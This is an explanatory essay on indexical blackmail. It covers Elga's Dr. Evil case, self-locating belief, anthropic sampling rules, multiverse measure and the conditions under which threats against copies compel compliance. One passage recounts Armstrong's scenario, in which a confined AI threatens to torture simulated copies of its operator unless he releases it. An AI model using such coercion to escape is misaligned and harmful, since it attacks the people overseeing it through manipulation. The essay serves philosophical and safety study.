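# Indexical blackmail and competition over measure in a multiverse

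## Copies, observer-moments and measure

Indexical blackmail is a threat that works by making the victim unsure which of several indistinguishable copies they are, when the blackmailer can punish some of those copies. Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. The victim may know everything about the situation except which person in it is "I". The philosopher Adam Elga opened the debate about such threats in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Alexey Turchin later applied similar reasoning in *Back to the Future* to superintelligent AI systems that compete across a multiverse to run most of the copies of a given mind.

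If the threats work, each rival gains by making more copies than the others. Whether they work depends on questions about belief, choice and personal identity. The terms used in these questions come from both philosophy and cosmology.

### Beliefs about who and where one is

Turchin gives a simple case in which someone makes 100 copies of a person and shuts each copy in a box. The boxes are the same inside, but 99 are red on the outside and one is green, and every copy knows this. Turchin says each copy should be 99% confident that it will see red when it steps out, because 99 of the 100 copies are in red boxes.

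A copy in a box may know every fact about the room, including the number, colour and position of the boxes, but lack a belief about which box they are in. Philosophers call this kind of belief a self-locating belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares the problem to having a complete map without knowing where the "you are here" arrow goes. David Lewis's example of two gods is an extreme case. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that the knowledge they lack cannot be knowledge of what the world is like, since they already have all of that.

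Philosophers usually represent such beliefs with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world (a complete way for things to be) together with one individual and one time in it, which Elga writes as a triple ⟨w, i, t⟩. The box case has one possible world and, at any moment, 100 centred worlds, 99 of them centred on someone in a red box. Elga calls two centred worlds similar when they belong to the same possible world and the situations they pick out feel exactly alike from the inside. The 99% figure follows from Elga's indifference principle, the contested rule that similar centred worlds should get equal credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1).

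Much of the literature counts in a unit smaller than the person, because people can be unsure what time it is as well as who they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one such unit, the observer-moment, in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience. In Bostrom's example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. At any point his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3. The answer is the same whether observer-moments last five seconds or an hour, provided that they all last equally long. Bostrom also suggests measuring their length in subjective time, so that a mind would have more observer-moments per second on a faster computer than on a slower one.

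Physicists and philosophers of cosmology who test theories of very large universes need a similar unit. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) uses the "observer-instant", an observer at a single time. It groups observer-instants by subjective state, meaning everything the observer believes about themselves and their surroundings, whether true or false. Observers in the same subjective state cannot tell which of them they are, however much they learn about one another. This is a useful way to read "indistinguishable" in blackmail cases. On this reading, the copies must have the same beliefs, but they need not match atom for atom or be in similar surroundings.

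### The two sampling assumptions

Most discussion of how to reason from one's own existence concerns two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in some reference class, the group of which they count as a typical member. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. The two rules agree in the box case, because the number of copies is fixed at 100, but they disagree when the number of observers depends on something the person does not know.

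Bostrom's Incubator, from the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, is nearly the smallest case in which this happens. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine makes one room containing a black-bearded man. If it lands heads, the machine makes two rooms, one containing a black-bearded man and the other a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up. Each man asks how likely it is that the coin landed tails. Then the lights come on, and a man who sees that his beard is black asks again.

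With SSA alone, the credence in tails in the dark is 1/2, the chance of the coin landing tails. A black beard is certain on tails and has probability 1/2 on heads, so by Bayes' theorem seeing one raises the credence in tails to (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. With SIA added, the credences in the dark are 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, because heads creates twice as many observers. Seeing a black beard then raises the credence in tails to (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

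| Credence that the coin fell tails | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both rules have a known problem. Burock (2025) restates the standard objection to SIA in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*. If the evidence equally supports two theories, one with a trillion observers in the universe and one with a trillion trillion, a philosopher who accepts SIA can conclude, without any experiment, that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely. SSA avoids that result, but its answers can change with the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

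Recent work has not converged. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) multiply the probability that someone with exactly one's own memories exists by the chance of being that person among the whole population. The first factor grows with the population and the second shrinks, which removes the built-in preference for crowded universes. They argue that the choice of reference class then makes no real difference, so long as the class is large enough for the question. Azhar and colleagues instead draw the reference class as narrowly as possible, around observers in one's own subjective state, and weight each possible universe by the number of such observer-instants it contains, which in practice is SIA. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling. Burock objects that the same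 arithmetic works for marbles as for observers whenever nobody has specified how the marble in one's hand was selected, so the rules do not depend on anything particular to observers.

A victim who is certain that the copies exist can set aside much of this dispute, being in the position of someone in one of the boxes. But the dispute matters a good deal if the victim suspects a bluff. Suppose the blackmailer claims to have made 99 copies, and the victim would otherwise give even odds that this is true. Under SIA, the victim's credence that the copies exist rises to 100/101, or about 99%. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 if the reference class contains only the victim and the copies.

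### Kinds of multiverse

A blackmailer with a powerful enough computer could make copies within one ordinary world. The more ambitious arguments depend on copies and rivals that already exist in places no signal can reach. These arguments draw on several different accounts of reality in which such copies and rivals would exist.

One measure comes from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett, every possible outcome of an event occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and a person who reads the result has a successor in every branch. Branches can have different weights. A branch's weight is the squared magnitude of the amplitude that the wave function assigns to it, and these weights match the probabilities of ordinary quantum theory.

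Another is a very large universe. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that standard Big Bang cosmology implies infinitely many planets and stars if space is flat or open, as the evidence of the time suggested. The theory of inflation, a period of exponential expansion in the early universe, has a similar implication. Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, explains why inflation almost never stops everywhere at once. In a simplified model, a third of an inflating region decays into a local universe, while the rest expands into two inflating regions, each as large as the original. Those two become four at the next step, and so on without end, so inflation produces infinitely many "pocket universes".

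If the universe is infinite and matter is distributed randomly enough, every finite arrangement of atoms should turn up again somewhere, including the one that makes up any particular person. Infinite size alone does not guarantee this repetition.

The largest multiverse contains all possible worlds. Philosophers call this view modal realism. The forum post *Shock Level 5* describes the physicist Max Tegmark's version, the mathematical universe hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists physically. Turchin's argument relies on a view of this kind. If everything possible exists, then so does an AI that wants to torture people, and so does one that wants to rescue them. This is a strong assumption, and it has less support from observation than the other two pictures.

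### Why infinitely many observers cannot simply be counted

In the box case, 99/100 of the copies are in red boxes. If there are infinitely many red boxes and infinitely many green ones, there is no such fraction. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) notes that the copies also cannot all have the same probability. Any positive probability, however small, would add up to more than 1 after finitely many copies, and a probability of zero would add up to zero instead of 1.

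The order of counting affects the result if we try to define the share by counting outward and seeing where it settles. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) illustrates this with the whole numbers. Half of them are even in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are even in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, which takes two odd numbers and then an even one, even though both lists contain every whole number exactly once.

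Cosmologists call this the measure problem. The 2012 paper found that some ways of weighting an eternally inflating universe satisfy the axioms of probability but are unacceptable on other grounds. Azhar and colleagues set the problem aside and work with universes of finite volume. They expect their conclusions to carry over once it is solved.

If infinitely many copies of a mind already exist, a rival who tries to win a contest by adding a trillion more leaves the number unchanged. Adding copies can help only if copies are weighted so that their total is finite and the new ones contribute to it.

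### Measure and its candidates

Measure is the weight given to an observer-moment in judging how likely one is to be that observer-moment, or how much it should count. *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014) formalizes this by giving each observation *k* a positive number μₖ, which represents how much it occurs. These numbers add up to 1. The content of the experience does not determine its number.

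An agent's share of some class of observer-moments is then the measure of the ones it occupies or controls, divided by the measure of the whole class:

share = (sum of μₖ over the agent's observer-moments) / (sum of μₖ over the class)

If all 100 copies in the boxes have equal measure, the red share is 99/100. If the copy in the green box had 99 times the measure of each of the others, the red share would be 99/198, or one half. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether the red boxes hold the majority. A copy's measure in the sense of probability can also differ from its measure in the sense of moral weight, since someone might think they are more likely to be one copy than another without thinking that the likelier copy's pain matters more.

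The simplest candidate is the number of copies, with each counted once. Turchin's central argument assumes this measure, which works only where the number is finite and it is clear what makes two copies distinct.

When copies are in different quantum branches, Turchin corrects the count by multiplying the number of copies in each branch by that branch's probability, or weight. Ten copies in a branch with weight 0.01 have a combined measure of 0.1, while a single copy in a branch with weight 0.9 has a measure of 0.9, nine times as much.

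Measure might also follow the amount of physical computation. Turchin takes this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the Ebborians, imaginary beings whose flat brains have a thickness and can split along it. A computer with thick circuits could similarly be sliced lengthwise while it runs a mind, leaving two thinner computers that each run that mind. If the two count double, and slicing adds nothing to the experience, then the thick computer seems to have counted double before it was sliced. Turchin extends this to energy, so that a mind whose computation uses more energy has more measure. The argument is at best suggestive, because someone who thinks that slicing creates a second mind can reject it without contradiction.

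The last candidate is the shortness of the description that locates an observer. This proposal is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney (2005) set it out on a mailing list in *UD + ASSA*, and *Summary of UDASSA* gives the details and credits ideas from Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark.

The universal distribution defines the measure of a pattern of information as the probability that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, outputs that pattern when given a random string of bits. A particular program *n* bits long has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of coming up at random, so the shortest programs contribute most, and a pattern's measure is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, one should regard one's present observer-moment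 as a random draw from all observer-moments, in which those of higher measure are more likely to be drawn.

Finney suspects that the measure of observers like us comes mainly from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that locates an observer within it. Two observers in the same universe share the first part, so their measures differ according to the length of the second. If one observer takes 10 more bits to locate, it has about 1/1024 of the other's measure. Exact copies still add measure, because each copy gives random programs another way to produce the same output.

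UDASSA has an advantage over plain counting because its weights have a finite total even when there are infinitely many observers. However, it can give identical observers different weights. Suppose that a million prisoners with identical experiences sit in numbered rooms, and that the shortest way to locate a prisoner is to give the room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 1,000,000 takes twenty. Leaving aside the bits that mark where a number ends, the prisoner in room 1 has about half a million times the measure of the prisoner in room 1,000,000, although only their room numbers differ. Under Elga's indifference principle, they would get equal credence. UDASSA is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can compute the universal distribution exactly, and changing the Turing machine can change the weights by a constant factor, which may be large.

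Turchin does not settle on one of the candidates. He supposes that a superintelligent AI with enough resources would work out the correct measure and find a way to obtain most of it. That may be so, but until then any claim about who would win a contest for measure depends on which measure is correct.

### When a copy continues a person

Each observer-moment has its own measure, but measure doesn't determine which later observer-moments belong to the same person as an earlier one. On the copy-friendly view of identity, a later observer-moment continues a person if it is similar enough to the earlier one, whatever its physical origin. Turchin describes this in terms of memory. If one observer-moment remembers another as the moment just before it, it is a next moment of the same person. No causal link is necessary, and a person can have many next moments at once.

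The rival view is that a person continues only through the right kind of causal or bodily connection. Some versions require an unbroken stream of consciousness, and others require the survival of the same living body or brain. On all of them, a perfect replica made elsewhere is a different person, even if it has the original's memories. Turchin argues against this view that either an immaterial soul exists or a copy is equal to the original. But these are not the only options, because someone can hold that bodies matter without believing in souls.

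The two views give different answers in the box case if one of the 100 people is the original. Suppose the experimenter asks this person, before any copying, what colour of box they expect to wake up in. On the copy-friendly view, the person has 100 continuations and should expect red with 99% confidence. On the rival view, they will wake up wherever the experimenter puts their body, and the 99 replicas are irrelevant.

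Suppose someone wakes in a box after the copying. They remember being the original, but know that the other 99 do too. Whatever theory of identity they hold, they cannot tell from their own experience whether they are the person whose body went to sleep or a replica with misleading memories. Elga's argument raises the same doubt, even though Elga treats the duplicate as a different person who is wrong about the past.

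A threat that relies on someone's doubt about which copy they are now does not require copy-friendly identity, but Turchin's proposal to rescue people by copying does. In that proposal, a benevolent AI creates many painless next moments for a person who is suffering beyond its reach. If those moments belong to other people, the AI has not helped the sufferer. A threat to recreate someone after death and punish them also requires copy-friendly identity. Turchin concedes that such a hostile resurrection would otherwise be impossible, because the one punished would be a replica.

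## What indexical blackmail is

### The Dr. Evil case

Elga published the Dr. Evil case in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2004. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) cannot reach him, so it sends him a message. The PDF writes that it has just made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its "skepticism lab". Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so both men are now reading the same message. If Dup's actions in the next ten minutes correspond to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

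The PDF begins its message "Dear Sir" and apologizes for not using a name, because a name would either mislead the reader or tell him whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. It speaks of actions that "correspond to" surrender because Dup has no real battlestation to give up. Elga also stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the PDF never sends false or misleading messages, so he cannot dismiss this one as a bluff.

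Dr. Evil knows that the PDF is threatening only Dup and cannot hurt the man on the moon. Elga gives him two ways to reason about the threat.

On the first, Dr. Evil is sure that he and Dup are in the same subjective state, so he ought to be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and does not surrender, the PDF will torture him. His plans are not worth that risk, so he ought to surrender.

The second is how he might have reasoned before the message arrived. He is certain that he is Dr. Evil and that nobody can get into his battlestation. He doesn't care how many duplicates the PDF makes or what happens to them. A duplicate would be just as certain of being Dr. Evil and would be wrong, but he sees that as the duplicate's problem.

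The second line has some appeal, since all that has happened on the moon is that a letter has arrived. Elga rejects it. He argues from the indifference principle that Dr. Evil should now be equally confident that he is Dup and that he is Dr. Evil, and concludes that he should surrender. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil believes in duplication technology but not in technology that can invent memories from scratch. Dr. Evil can therefore trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, and doubts only whether that life was his own.

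Whether Dr. Evil should surrender depends on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values ought to guide his actions. Elga's argument is almost entirely about belief, so someone can accept that Dr. Evil should doubt who he is and still deny that he should surrender. Elga himself is "not entirely comfortable" with the surrender, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making copies of his own.

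### Where the name comes from

Elga does not call the PDF's message blackmail, and his case does not involve AI. Rolf Nelson, a blogger, connected it to AI in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Nelson had proposed deterring a rogue AI by making it suspect it was in a simulation built for that purpose, and noticed that Elga had described something similar with humans. Nelson also guessed that Elga, if asked, would honestly say he would not let himself be deterred.

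In a scenario Stuart Armstrong described in 2010, the AI is the blackmailer. It is confined to a computer and tells its operator, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, make each one live through the past five minutes exactly as he did, and torture every copy that refuses to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is really outside the computer.

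The phrase "indexical blackmail" appears in a forum post by Turchin about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Turchin lists it without explanation among several ways an AI could go wrong, such as a programming error or a hacker's joke. A reader who had searched for the phrase and found nothing asked for a link. Turchin could not find the original but thought the idea had appeared somewhere on the same forum. As Turchin remembered it, an AI in a box makes many copies of a person and tells the person so. The person must then release the AI or face a 999 in 1,000 chance of torture. The reader knew the thought experiment well, but not by that name.

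In a later paper, Turchin retells the story with a million copies and calls it "a known idea", but does not use the term "indexical blackmail". The term is rare and has no standard definition. Closely related threats also go by other names. For example, the forum question *Is acausal extortion possible?* builds on Armstrong's case but concerns a distant simulator who never contacts the victim.

### A definition

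The cases of Elga and Armstrong have enough in common to support a working definition. A blackmailer makes a demand and threatens punishment, and four conditions hold:

1. Copies of the victim exist, or will exist, in the blackmailer's power.
2. The victim cannot tell, at the moment of choosing, whether they are the original or a copy.
3. The blackmailer will punish a copy if that copy itself refuses.
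4. The victim believes all of this.

Taking away one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

If there are no copies and never will be, the blackmailer is bluffing. The bluff works as well as a real threat if the victim believes it, but nobody suffers when the victim refuses.

The blackmailer has to claim that both an original and copies exist. Suppose the PDF had written instead that Dr. Evil does not exist, that there is no moon base, and that the reader is a lone brain in a vat. Elga thinks it reasonable to give very little credence to such hypotheses, which conflict with most of what a person believes about the world. The PDF's actual message changes Dr. Evil's picture of the world very little. It adds one more person and makes him unsure whether he is the original or the copy, and the indifference principle does not allow him to consider it more likely that he is the original.

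The threat can also work with copies that do not exist yet. Dave cannot infer that he is the original from the AI's statement that it has yet to make the copies, because a copy reliving those five minutes would read the same words and could wrongly draw the same conclusion. For this to work, the copies must live through the moment of choice. If the AI instead made copies who woke up afterwards, remembering that they had refused, Dave would know while choosing that he was not one of them. He would then have reason to fear for himself only on the copy-friendly view of identity, on which those later copies would continue him.

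The second condition fails if there is any visible difference between the two battlestations, such as a scratch that Dr. Evil knows is on his console but that the PDF left off the replica. Dr. Evil sees the scratch and refuses without risk. Dup sees that it is missing and surrenders, but this doesn't help the PDF because Dup's controls are not connected to a bomb.

Without the third condition, a victim may have reason to fear the threat but no reason to comply. If the PDF will torture Dup whatever he does, surrendering cannot help the reader, whichever man he is. Surrendering also cannot help a selfish reader if the PDF will torture Dup when *Dr. Evil* refuses, because the only person who could prevent the torture, Dr. Evil, would not suffer it. A selfish reader would then have a reason to surrender only if he treated his own choice as evidence of what the other man will do.

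Finally, suppose that everything in the message is true but Dr. Evil throws it away unread. He feels no doubt and launches the bomb. Dup, who is in the same state of mind, throws away his copy too, and the PDF tortures him. The threat is real, but it gains the PDF nothing because neither man believes it when he chooses what to do.

### When complying is the better bet

A victim who accepts the doubt still has to weigh the punishment against the demand. Let *N* be the number of copies, *T* the harm to a copy that refuses, and *C* the cost to the original of complying, with *T* and *C* on the same scale. Assume that a copy who complies loses nothing, that an original who refuses loses nothing, and that the victim cares only about what happens to the person they now are. With equal credence over all *N* + 1 people, the victim has an *N*/(*N* + 1) chance of being a copy and a 1/(*N* + 1) chance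 of being the original. The expected losses are then:

refusing: *N*/(*N* + 1) × *T*

complying: 1/(*N* + 1) × *C*

Both have the same denominator, so complying is better when

*N* × *T* > *C*

With one copy, Dr. Evil should surrender if *T* exceeds *C*, meaning that torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) agree with Elga that he should surrender, on the same condition that his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans.

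With 1,000 copies, complying is better when *T* exceeds a thousandth of *C*. Suppose that Dr. Evil would endure at most 30 days of torture to destroy the Earth, and that torture is bad in proportion to how long it lasts. Surrendering is then as bad for him as 30 days of torture. The table shows how he should respond if the PDF threatens a week of torture.

| Copies | Chance of being a copy | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | Shortest torture that would make him surrender |
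|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 days | 15 days | just over 30 days |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 7 days (nearly) | 43 minutes | just over 43 minutes |

He should refuse if there is one copy and surrender if there are 1,000. The extra copies only double his expected loss from refusing, which can never exceed the week threatened in the PDF. Their main effect is to cut his expected loss from complying from 15 days to 43 minutes, because he is now almost sure that he is in a replica and has no real battlestation to lose. If he is in fact the original, he gives up his whole plan because he is nearly certain that surrendering changes nothing. With the million copies in Turchin's version, surrendering is the better choice as long as the threatened harm exceeds a millionth of what the original would lose by complying.

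More generally, complying is better when the victim's odds of being a copy, multiplied by *T*, exceed *C*. Equal credence makes those odds *N* to 1. Azhar and colleagues consider equal credence a reasonable default but deny that Elga has shown it is required. If there is one copy and Dr. Evil remains 90% confident that he is the original, his odds of being a copy are 1 to 9, and he should surrender only if the torture would be more than nine times as bad as losing his plans.

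The odds also change if the victim suspects a bluff. Let *p* be the credence that the victim would give to the copies' existence before taking account of their own place among the observers. For a victim who reasons by SIA, which favours hypotheses with many observers, the odds of being a copy are *p* × *N* to 1, so complying is better when

*p* × *N* × *T* > *C*

If the blackmailer claims 99 copies and there is an even chance of a bluff, a victim who uses SIA should comply if *T* is more than about a fiftieth of *C*. Under SSA, with a reference class of only the victim and any copies, the odds of being a copy stay below *p* to 1 − *p*, however large *N* is. In the same example, *T* has to be slightly greater than *C*, and adding copies never brings the threshold below *C*. A blackmailer who is not fully believed therefore gains a lot by claiming more copies if the victim uses SIA, but very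 little if the victim uses SSA with this reference class.

### How it differs from similar threats and arguments

A blackmailer can also threaten copies whom the victim merely cares about. The victim knows they are the original, and the blackmailer promises to hurt the copies if the original refuses. This works like threatening someone's children. If the victim gives each copy's suffering a weight *w*, where 1 means as much as their own, they should comply when *w* × *N* × *T* exceeds *C*. When *w* is 1, this is the same inequality as before, so the arithmetic alone does not distinguish the two kinds of threat.

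A threat to hurt copies of someone can work through his concern for them or through his fear that he is one. Only the fear can move a selfish victim such as Dr. Evil, who gives duplicates a weight of 0, so the PDF's message has to make him less sure that he is the original. Armstrong's AI may benefit from both, since Dave might pity the copies as well as fear that he is one.

Like indexical blackmail, Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that we may well be living in a computer simulation, raises doubt about where we are, but it involves no demand or punishment. A story that Elga takes from the philosopher Hartry Field shows the difference. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences all come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that a great many of the brains are in exactly his state of mind, the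 indifference principle requires him to be confident that he is one of them. This may disturb him, but it gives him no particular reason to stop dusting or to carry on. He would have a reason to carry on if the owner of the vats announced that any brain that decided to stop dusting would be punished, and the case would then meet all four conditions.

Pascal's mugging is a different puzzle about threats and promises, in which a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in the post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers: 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The number in the threat has four arrows and is far larger still. The stranger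 is almost certainly lying, but the chance that the threat is true is not nearly small enough to offset the number of people at stake, so a simple expected-value calculation favours paying.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a version in which the mugger promises a reward instead of making a threat. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

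The victim has no doubt about who they are in either version. A person who ignored all probabilities below one in a billion would be safe from both muggers. The same rule would not help Dr. Evil, who has a one-half probability of being tortured if he refuses. The harm in his case is an ordinary human amount of pain.

Indexical blackmail is more like Pascal's mugging when the victim thinks the copies unlikely and reasons by SIA. Suppose a blackmailer claims to have made a trillion copies, and the victim's initial credence in this is one in a billion. Then *p* × *N* is 1,000, and the victim ends up about 99.9% confident of being a copy. As in Pascal's mugging, an absurdly large claim makes up for a lack of evidence, but here it does so by turning a tiny probability into a large one.

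One of Pascal's objections in Bostrom's dialogue also applies here. Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. If a victim's initial credence in the copies falls at least as fast as the claimed number rises, *p* × *N* does not grow, so the blackmailer gains nothing by naming a larger number.

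## Should the victim doubt which copy they are?

Elga offers a proof that Dr. Evil's credence in being the duplicate should be one half. Critics have mostly attacked one step of the proof, and some still accept its conclusion.

### What the principle requires

Elga states the indifference principle as follows: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Centred worlds count as similar only if they belong to the same possible world. Without this restriction, any two situations that feel the same would deserve equal credence, and you would have to think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat, in a very different world, as that you are the person you take yourself to be. Elga calls this stronger claim absurd. His own principle lets people judge how probable each possible world is, and only tells them how to divide that probability among the indistinguishable people within it.

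Elga motivates the principle with the case of O'Leary, who is spending the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure which of the two times it is, because he would remember no earlier awakening at either one. Dr. Evil is in a similar position, because he remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind but knows that Dup has the same memories.

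Weatherson (2005) points out in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that the principle needs a small repair before it applies to realistic cases. A centred world settles every detail, including those the person doesn't know. Suppose we replace O'Leary with Leslie, a scientist who knows only that the half-life of a new element is between one and two nanoseconds. She gives zero credence to each of the infinitely many exact values in that range. She therefore gives zero credence to every centred world, which satisfies the principle even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening. Dr. Evil could escape the PDF's threat just by hearing about such an element. Weatherson's repair is to apply the rule directly to descriptions such as "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup", whatever else the person is unsure about. He thinks Elga should accept this.

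### Elga's proof

The proof begins with a case called Duplication. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment. The next morning, both men wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance, so he wonders which of the two he is. Elga wants to show that Al should have credence 1/2 that he is Al.

Duplication involves no known chance that could guide Al's credence, so Elga adds a coin toss. In Toss-and-Duplication, the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then duplicate Al however it lands. The toss doesn't affect the copying, so Al should be as confident that he is Al as he would be in Duplication.

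When he wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about his credences:

1. P(heads) = 10%. Al knew the chance beforehand, and waking up has told him nothing about the toss.
2. P(heads, given HA or TA) = 10%. If Al learned that he was Al, this would tell him nothing about the coin, because the copying happens in the same way on heads and tails.
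3. P(heads, given HA or TD) = 10%. Al's credence in heads would also stay the same if he learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

By premise 2, HA has a tenth of the combined probability of HA and TA, so TA is nine times as probable as HA. By premise 3, TD is also nine times as probable as HA, so TA and TD are equally probable. Premise 1 implies that they add up to 90%, so each is 45% and HA is 5%. Heads has a total probability of 10%, which leaves 5% for HD.

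| | He is Al | He is the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any chance other than 0 or 1 would give the same result as 10%. Elga also shows how to apply the argument to any pair of similar centred worlds, so equal credence also applies when there are many copies.

Elga regards premise 3 as the controversial one and defends it with another case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but let only one man wake up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. The man who wakes immediately knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is exactly the information in premise 3.

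Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should still be 10%. It was 10% the night before, when Al was already certain that someone would wake up in just this state however the coin landed. He has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss.

One objection is that the man who wakes remembers being Al, so he should trust his memory and conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that Al could then know in advance that whoever woke up would be confident of heads, even though the coin had a 90% chance of landing tails. Elga also rejects a more moderate view, which he credits to Jim Pryor, that the memories count for a little and should raise the man's credence in heads slightly above 10%.

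Some readers may doubt that waking up in Coma is equivalent to waking up in Toss-and-Duplication and then learning the information in premise 3. Elga answers with a version in which both men wake and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. A man who is still awake then has learned exactly this information. Elga then shortens the delay to zero, which gives the original Coma case.

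### Does the Coma case assume the conclusion?

Azhar and colleagues accept the first two premises, and they agree that Al's credence in Coma settles whether premise 3 is true. But they deny that Al has learned nothing relevant to the toss. He was certain the night before that he was Al, but now he is unsure, and he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. His credence in heads therefore depends on how confident he should be that he is Al, which is the question Elga set out to answer.

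They make the point with Bayes' theorem. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al when he wakes in Toss-and-Duplication. If he then learns that HA or TD is true, his credence in heads becomes:

P(heads) = 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

The answer is 10%, as Elga says, only when *a* is 1/2. If *a* is 0.9, for example, it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. Azhar and colleagues therefore conclude that Elga's reasoning is circular. When they repeat his algebra with the general formula in place of premise 3, the result is whatever value of *a* Al started with, and no value leads to a contradiction.

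Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, had already criticized Elga's proof by comparing it to the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens one of the others to show that it is empty. The contestant does better by switching to the remaining door, but many people see no reason to switch. Marcoci argues that Elga's proof relies on the same kind of mistaken reasoning.

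Elga told Azhar and colleagues by email that he could avoid circularity by assuming premise 3 without defending it, as something plausible even to someone not already committed to the indifference principle. They agreed that this would work, but said that they do not find premise 3 independently plausible.

Their calculation shows that anyone who accepts the first two premises must accept or reject premise 3 and the indifference principle together, but it does not show that premise 3 is false. Someone who rejects premise 3 might be 90% confident of being Al in Toss-and-Duplication. In Coma, the same person would have to wake up 50% confident that a coin with a 10% chance of heads had landed heads. If that seems wrong, the intuition is a reason to accept premise 3 that does not depend on the indifference principle. But the case is unusual, and people can reasonably lack the intuition. *On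 the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise makes the general point that the laws of probability do not imply the principle, so any defence of it has to rest on assumptions about what is plausible.

Azhar and colleagues object to the proof but still accept the principle as a reasonable default, so they continue to think Dr. Evil should surrender.

### Weatherson's objections

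Weatherson rejects the principle as well as the proof. He raises several objections and does not think they are equally strong.

One objection to Elga's principle concerns his assumption that two people whose experiences feel the same have the same evidence about who they are. Externalists about evidence deny this. On a view like Timothy Williamson's, evidence depends on what a person knows, so someone who knows that they have hands has evidence that they are not a brain in a vat, even if some brain in a vat feels exactly as they do. John Campbell holds that even the experiences can differ. Two prisoners in duplicate cells who look at duplicate coffee cups have different experiences because they are looking at different cups. On Campbell's view, Elga's principle may be true but hardly ever applies. Weatherson says this is "not a devastating objection". Elga presumably rejects both views,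 and citing them against him without argument would beg the question.

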